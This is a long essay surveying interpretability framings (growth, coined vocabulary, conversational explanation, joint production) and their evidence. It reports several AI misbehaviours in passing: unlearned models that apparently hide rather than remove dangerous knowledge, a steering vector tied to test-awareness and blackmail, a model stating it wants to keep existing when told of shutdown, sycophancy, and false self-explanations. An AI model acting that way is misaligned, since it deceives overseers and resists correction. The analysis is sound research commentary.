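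Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers usually test them by asking the model questions on the forbidden subject and checking whether its score falls. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to study public models that had been through several of these methods. Most of the methods had lowered the score, but they appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

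In the same study, the neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. An engineer who only wanted a detector would choose the classifier. The discovery about unlearning came from asking how the methods lowered the score.

The deepest objection is that a tool can work for reasons nobody understands. The lamp shows what that costs. Adding (1, 1) to the first network's activations while one switch is up turns the lamp off. There are two explanations:

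- The vector acts like raising the other switch.
- The vector lowers the output by 1.

With one switch up, both explanations predict an output of 0, so the vector would pass a task that tested only this case. With neither switch up, the first explanation predicts 1, because one switch would now seem to be up. The second predicts −1, because the activations become (1, 1) and 1 − 2 × 1 is −1, a value the lamp network never produces in normal use. Someone who had only the vector and its perfect score would discover this failure only when it happened. Knowing the formula A − 2B would let them predict it without running the network, which is the skill de Regt has in mind.

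Choosing better tasks can answer much of this objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls for a "pragmatic" approach, but a stricter one, in which researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against rival explanations. Testing the lamp with neither switch up is a way to test rival explanations. For Sonnet 4.5, the rivals are that the vector removes suspicion of a test and that it adds a tendency to misbehave. Researchers could apply the vector to a model that they have good reason to think behaves well and never suspects tests. If that model began to blackmail people, the second explanation would look much more likely.

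### Which came first, the results or the words

The change of priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic looks at first like a change of metaphor, from the microscope to the workshop or the crime laboratory. If a new metaphor caused the change, it should have appeared before the new methods.

Google DeepMind's team changed its research before it published its essay about pragmatism. It worked on SAEs through much of 2024, published its negative results in March 2025 and immediately reduced that work. The essay followed in December. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had already reported that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Access to models can't explain the change, since the team could study Google's models both before and after it. Nanda and colleagues deny that they were trying to prove themselves useful to Google,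 but one would expect them to deny this whether or not it was true.

Nanda recalls that in the first half of 2024 the team kept improving its measures of reconstruction but learned little. The team then moved from asking whether it was on the way to a complete decomposition of the model to asking "what can we do with this technique?", and ran the tests that SAEs failed only after that. If the picture of an instrument slowly coming into focus had made reconstruction look like progress, it would have delayed those tests by about six months, which would make them an example of the missing tests that are hard to find.

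But reconstruction error is also easy to calculate, and researchers like numbers they can improve. The team might have spent the same six months on it even if they had thought of SAEs as a kind of file compression. Nanda gave his account from memory, after the results were known. The team's plans and messages from early 2024 would be much better evidence.

Anthropic's case suggests more clearly that metaphor did not drive the change in research. Its team changed what it works on but kept writing about inspecting activations and what happens inside a model. If the team's choices had closely followed its imagery, the imagery would have had to change first. Lindsey instead attributes the change to the difficulty of a complete account, the fact that what models write now reveals less, and incidents that need explaining.

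## Growth, language and conversation as other ways to describe the work

Anthropic's team kept its imagery even as its research changed. Other researchers have proposed new ways to describe neural networks, hoping that new research will follow. Some compare training to growth, some compare interpretability to learning a language, and some want explanation to be a conversation in which the model acts as a teacher. Three researchers at Sony AI go further and argue that an explanation doesn't exist until people, tools and a model produce it together.

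### Training as growth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". People who describe training as growth assume that a network's history explains something about the result. By analogy, an anatomist who examined only adults could describe the navel in perfect detail and never learn that it is the scar left by the umbilical cord, which carried food before birth.

Interpretability researchers usually study models whose weights no longer change, so they can easily overlook how a structure arose. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) takes the comparison with growth almost literally and treats fragments of text as cells. For each fragment, it calculates a list of "susceptibilities", which roughly measure how much each attention head matters to predicting that fragment. The paper uses this list as a biologist would use a record of which genes are active in a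 cell. A program called UMAP then places the fragments on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and the paper compares maps from different stages of training.

The model had only 3 million weights. During training, fragments that complete a repeated phrase, such as the second "cat" when "the cat" appears twice, separated from the rest. Researchers already knew the circuit that handles such repetitions, so the separation was a useful check on the method. The maps also showed a previously unnoticed structure, a "spacing fin" of fragments that involve counting spaces. When the researchers trained four copies of the model from different random starting points, the same kinds of fragments appeared in the same parts of the map.

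The agreement between the four copies is some evidence that the patterns were in the networks and weren't an accident of one training run. But UMAP reduces many dimensions to two, and the shapes it draws depend partly on its settings. The researchers described training as growth but still relied on sight, since a fin on a map, like a saliency map, is a picture that people recognise at a glance.

Researchers can also ask how a network's methods form without comparing it to an embryo. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues followed the training of a small network that learned to add on a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples and got new sums wrong, then much later began to get them right quite suddenly. The researchers could measure how much of the finished network's wave-based method was present at each stage only because they had already worked that method out. It had been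 forming gradually while the network still did badly on new sums, and the sudden improvement came as the network shed its memorised answers. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this study, although the study's own title uses the term "mechanistic interpretability".

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Someone who thinks of a network as grown may also ask what it grew on. The most direct way to find out which training examples caused a behaviour would be to retrain the model without each one in turn, but this would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the answer by calculating how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly more or less.

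The simplest possible case is a model that learns one number, the average of its training examples. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. For this model, the estimated effect of dropping an example is

estimated change = −(example − average) / number of examples

For the 9, that gives −4/3, or about −1.3. The true change is −2, because the average of the remaining 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is poor with three examples, but with a thousand it would be off by only about 0.1%. In 2021, though, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates could be quite wrong for deep networks.

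Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless got interesting results in 2023 from models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, a model answered a message about shutting it down by saying that it wanted to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages mostly shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they were related to the answer in meaning, with themes such as survival instinct and human-like emotions in AI. The largest model seems to have learned from the passages at a more abstract level, which would be hard to discover from its activations alone.

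Researchers have described this question, too, in the older vocabulary of seeing. "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, introduced influence functions to modern machine learning. When Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's wrong-language replies to half-translated training examples, their first lead came from a tool for "reading" activations.

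The growth metaphor obscures the role of developers, who choose the data, the rewards and when to stop training, whereas parents don't choose most of what happens to an embryo. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because the company decided to train on users' ratings, and saying that the model grew that way leaves out this decision. Knowing how a structure formed can also reveal little about what it does now. The navel, for example, is left over from the umbilical cord but no longer carries food. Outsiders can rarely study a model's growth unless the company publishes copies from earlier stages of training.

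### New words for a network's concepts

Labels such as "deception" and "sentiment" fit a network only if it sorts the world roughly as English speakers do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that it doesn't. They compare interpretability to communication between speakers with different concepts. They think people should coin words for networks' concepts, as they already do when they need to refer to something new.

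The lamp network shows how an English label can mislead. Neuron B is active whenever its two inputs add up to more than 1, a condition English has no single word for. With ordinary switches, this happens only when both are up, so "both up" seemed the natural name for what B represents. But if an electrician fits dimmers and sets both to 0.6, B is 0.2, although neither is fully up.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description of a network's concept may always be possible, but they reply that people need short words to build on. Anyone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would have trouble talking about houseboats. They also hope that unfamiliar labels will guard against wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable and called it the "sentiment neuron". Writing "sentiment" with a small M for "machine" takes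 little effort and is probably a good habit, because it would remind readers that the network's version may differ from theirs.

To teach a network a new word, the researchers add an entry to its table of embeddings. They write prompts that contain the word, pair them with the kind of answer they want, and adjust the entry until such answers become more likely. Because they change only that entry, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word. In one experiment they taught a Gemma model a word for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally said 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses would have found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

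That word conveys a human concept to a network. Interpretability needs words that convey a network's concepts to humans, so the researchers also trained a word for Gemma's own concept of a good answer, using answers that Gemma had scored high or low. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, compared with 3.2 for those requested as "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one for "extremely" good and refused on safety grounds for "extremely not" good. Gemma therefore apparently gives high scores to rich language and low scores to refusals, but a researcher could have learned the same by sorting the answers by score.

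In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, and then asked Gemma what the words meant. To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version closed on average.

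| What the prompt contained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description, written by a Gemini model from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire | 83% |
| Gemma's first one-word synonym | 25% |
| The best of Gemma's one-word synonyms | 39% |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well, given that Gemma had not been given the words' meanings. For wrong answers, Gemma's description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

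The single words are odder. In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a Gemini model's answers became much shorter too. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that machines treat as equivalent and people don't.

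One reason to doubt this is that some of the effect may come from asking for any particular kind of answer. On the measure in the table, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap, but the ordinary word "text" closed 60%. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be short. In addition, some of the model's output is left over from the starting point, as with the natural language autoencoder. The researchers had started the embedding of Gemma's short-answer word from the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for that word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

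Better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, for patterns that didn't match known human ideas. They turned these patterns into puzzles and showed AlphaZero's solutions to four leading grandmasters, who all did better on new puzzles afterwards. With only four players, it's hard to say how much of the gain came from practice. But the players did seem to learn something that the researchers had found by looking inside the program.

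A new word here is a list of trained numbers, which the comparison with language can obscure. Typing the word into a prompt is a form of steering, and it can work even if nobody understands the word. People can also use the idea of alien concepts to defend a bad tool. When people can't tell a saliency map of a trained network from one of a random network, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the two may really be the same, or that human measures may be unable to describe the machine's concepts. The second explanation could excuse almost any failed test, so anyone who thinks a map shows a concept that people lack should have to use it to predict something.

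### Learning from a model that adapts to its listener

A complete list of a model's features doesn't help someone who can't understand it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) ask what a person learns. They contrast "inspective" methods, which open the black box, with a conversation in which the model helps a person understand it. They say the model should offer help without waiting for the right question, keep track over many turns of what the person knows and misunderstands, and adjust its explanations to fit. They compare the model to a teacher, whose success depends on what the student understands.

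The conversation would therefore succeed if it changed the person, so that they could predict how the model will behave on new examples or improve the model. Nanda is a co-author, and his team at Google DeepMind later adopted similar tests under the name of pragmatic interpretability.

The paper's examples are imaginary. In one, researchers ablate parts of a model while asking it to describe what has changed, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A model trying to deceive them would have to keep its account consistent with what the interventions revealed. This seems worth trying, but the damage from ablation may also make a model say strange things, and researchers would need to rule that out before concluding that it was lying.

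*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the general idea. It reports that a review of 34 systems that explain AI decisions found that interactive ones, which adapt to the user, helped people most and were the least common.

Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Some saw only the advice, while others could also explore explanations of it on a dashboard or by chatting. In one version, a language model ran the chat.

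People with explanations followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Those whose first judgement had been right were more likely to abandon it for bad advice, most of all when a language model ran the chat. That group also understood less well which facts about an applicant mattered than people who used the other explanations. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do.

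This isn't quite a test of what Kim and colleagues propose, because the chat explained a separate loan model and didn't build a detailed picture of each user. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the model did explain its own answers, though without a conversation. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions similar to one it had already answered. When people could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Some plausible details in the explanations led people to change a right prediction to a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work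 dangerous.

The most promising result comes from combining conversation with a display of the model's internal state. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment with 246 people on how a chatbot's behaviour can drift during a long conversation. Seeing a display of the model's activations that changed with the conversation helped people anticipate and evaluate its behaviour better, without the model having to explain anything.

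Before anyone proposed conversation as a framing, researchers had also tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested several standard tools in 2020 and found that few clearly helped. The conversation framing adds the question of whether it helps if the model adapts to the person.

Describing the work as conversation suggests that the model knows the answer. Claude's account of adding numbers by carrying the 1 was false, and a model that patiently taught people a false account of itself would only spread the error more effectively. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do, but hope that a person and a model can work it out together. They recommend inspective methods where a model may be deceptive. A model that keeps track of its listener could also learn to say whatever satisfies the listener.

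Two people will rarely have the same conversation with a model, so one can't easily check what the other learned. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary afterwards, like the minutes of a meeting. Many models now also take actions. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi (2026) want oversight of an AI agent from when it forms its goals to the outcome of its actions, because one decision affects the next. Asking the agent about itself provides only part of that oversight.

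### Explanations that people and tools make together

*Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) objects to an assumption that most other interpretability researchers share, that an explanation sits in the model before anyone looks for it. The three Sony researchers argue that explanations emerge from a particular combination of model, tool, reader and setting. They want researchers to stop neglecting what each of these contributes, including who chose the tool and who had no say.

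They take this view from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who took the idea of diffraction from Haraway. When light passes through two narrow slits, the waves overlap. The light is brighter where two crests meet and cancels out where a crest meets a trough, so a screen behind the slits shows bright and dark bands. If physicists measure which slit each particle of light goes through, the bands disappear. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that one can't describe what happens without describing the apparatus, and Barad extended this to knowledge in general.

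Morreale and colleagues set out three "optics", or ways of thinking about what a tool does, and write each as a set of formulas. In words, the formulas are:

| Optic | What the tool produces | What the explanation is |
|---|---|---|
| Refraction | A version of the model that is practically identical to it, as if through a perfect lens | The reader's interpretation of that version |
| Reflection | A distorted version that depends on the tool as well as the model, as in an imperfect mirror | The reader's interpretation of the distorted version |
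| Diffraction | A separate result for each combination of model, tool, reader and setting, which together form a pattern | The reader's interpretation of the pattern, which also changes the reader |

The diffraction formulas compactly state a philosophical position. They include a boundary, which Barad calls a "cut", that determines which results enter the pattern. Nobody could use them to calculate anything, because they don't specify how to combine a model with a reader.

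The network with two identical units is a good argument for the diffraction metaphor. Removing one unit, removing both, and copying in a 5 seem to give contradictory evidence about what h1 does, but someone who compares all three results can work out that the units are duplicates.

The best real example in the paper comes from Anthropic's attribution graphs, where researchers had grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues found that some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. The label therefore came partly from the researchers' knowledge of the prompt. A feature that responds to Michael Jackson might still help the model identify Michael Jordan, if it detects a famous Michael whose surname begins with J. Researchers can test the group by suppressing it and checking whether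 the model still names the sport Jordan played. If it doesn't, that would support grouping the features together but wouldn't justify the label.

Morreale and colleagues haven't tested their approach on real users. They describe an imaginary program for studying AI-generated music, in which a developer replaces "sacred" with "religious" in a prompt, varies the training songs and collects listeners' comments on the results. The developer might discover that organs and choirs appear only when the training songs include music from one region. As evidence that the same behavior can have more than one explanation, they cite Méloux and colleagues, who found many equally good circuits in XOR networks. That experiment comes closest to an empirical study of the question, and its researchers described it in the ordinary language of circuits.

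Diffraction is also an optical metaphor, concerned with light and what appears on a screen, but it replaces the lens with overlapping waves and so is a better reminder that the apparatus matters. It gives little help in deciding that an explanation is wrong, because nothing determines which explanations should cancel, whereas in physics equations determine which waves do.

### Facts that hold whoever looks

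Successful interventions seem to count against the idea that explanations don't exist until people produce them. Replacing Texas with California in Claude's activations would have produced "Sacramento" even if the researcher had never heard of either state. The three tests of the duplicate units can be compared because the network had two identical units before anyone tested it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the opposite view to the Sony researchers. They think that a network contains implicit explanations, which interpretability researchers extract, and that without these an explanation could be faithful only to the model's outputs and not to its steps. They separate this from Explanatory Optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand the methods a network learns. Someone could therefore accept that there are facts inside a network and still doubt that anyone will understand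 them. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, whom Morreale and colleagues cite, strongly doubts it, arguing that human and machine abstractions have no common standard. However, the four grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's abstractions.

The best reply to the objection starts from Bohr's point that results can depend on the apparatus without depending on anyone's opinion, since any physicist who sets up the same slits and detectors gets the same pattern. Similarly, the Texas experiment shows that replacing certain numbers at certain layers changes the answer to a certain prompt. It doesn't show that "Texas" is the right name for those numbers, that they form a natural group, or that no other group would have worked as well. Morreale and colleagues also concede that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly converge on it.

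This reply is consistent with the moderate part of their position, which is that names, groupings and questions come from people, and researchers should say how they chose them. But it means conceding the more radical part. If different methods keep converging, the simplest explanation is that they are responding to something already in the network. Morreale and colleagues write that "there is no stable edge detector neuron", only activity that appears related to edges because of what observers know. That is hard to reconcile with the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues, whose hand-set replacement worked much as the original did. Barad's ideas came from quantum physics, where measuring a particle disturbs it, but a network's weights are stored in a file and stay the same whether or not anyone opens it.

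### The framings compared

Most of the questions that these framings are supposed to bring up were already under study.

| Neglected question | Framing that brings it up | Did people raise it without changing the metaphor? |
|---|---|---|
| How did a structure arise in training? | Growth | Yes. Nanda and colleagues followed a circuit through training |
| Which training data caused a behaviour? | Growth | Yes. Koh and Liang traced "black-box predictions" |
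| Do human words fit what a network represents? | Language | Partly. Olah and colleagues found neurons that no single word described, but they didn't coin new words |
| Can people predict a model better after an explanation? | Conversation | Yes. Hase and Bansal tested this for standard tools |
| Does it help if the model adapts to the person? | Conversation | Apparently not. The idea draws on research into teaching |
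| How much does an explanation depend on how people produce it? | Joint production | Partly. Méloux and colleagues studied the methods, but not readers or institutions |

None of these four framings is mainly about when to rely on a model, which Afroogh and colleagues would make the priority. They want experts to check an AI system's outputs against established knowledge and real results instead of explaining a black box to its users. They distinguish trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on a good record even if nobody knows what happens inside the system.

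In the last table, "main" marks what people who use a framing chiefly count as understanding, and "partly" marks what they value as a means or a by-product. The ratings are judgement calls, and individual researchers often combine several framings. Joint production has no "main" entry because its supporters care most about who takes part in an explanation and who is responsible for it, and none of the five meanings covers that.

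| Framing | Naming the parts | Predicting behaviour | Changing behaviour | Explaining how it came about | Knowing when to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the black box | Main | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ashby's sealed box | No | Main | Partly | No | Partly |
| Microscope | Main | Partly | No | No | No |
| Brain scan | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Main |
| Circuit | Main | Partly | Partly | No | No |
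| Reading thoughts | Main | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Practical skill | No | Main | Main | No | Partly |
| Forensic investigation | Partly | No | Partly | Main | Partly |
| Growth | Partly | Partly | No | Main | No |
| Language | Main | Partly | Main | No | No |
| Conversation | No | Main | Main | No | No |
| Joint production | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Verification | No | Partly | No | No | Main |
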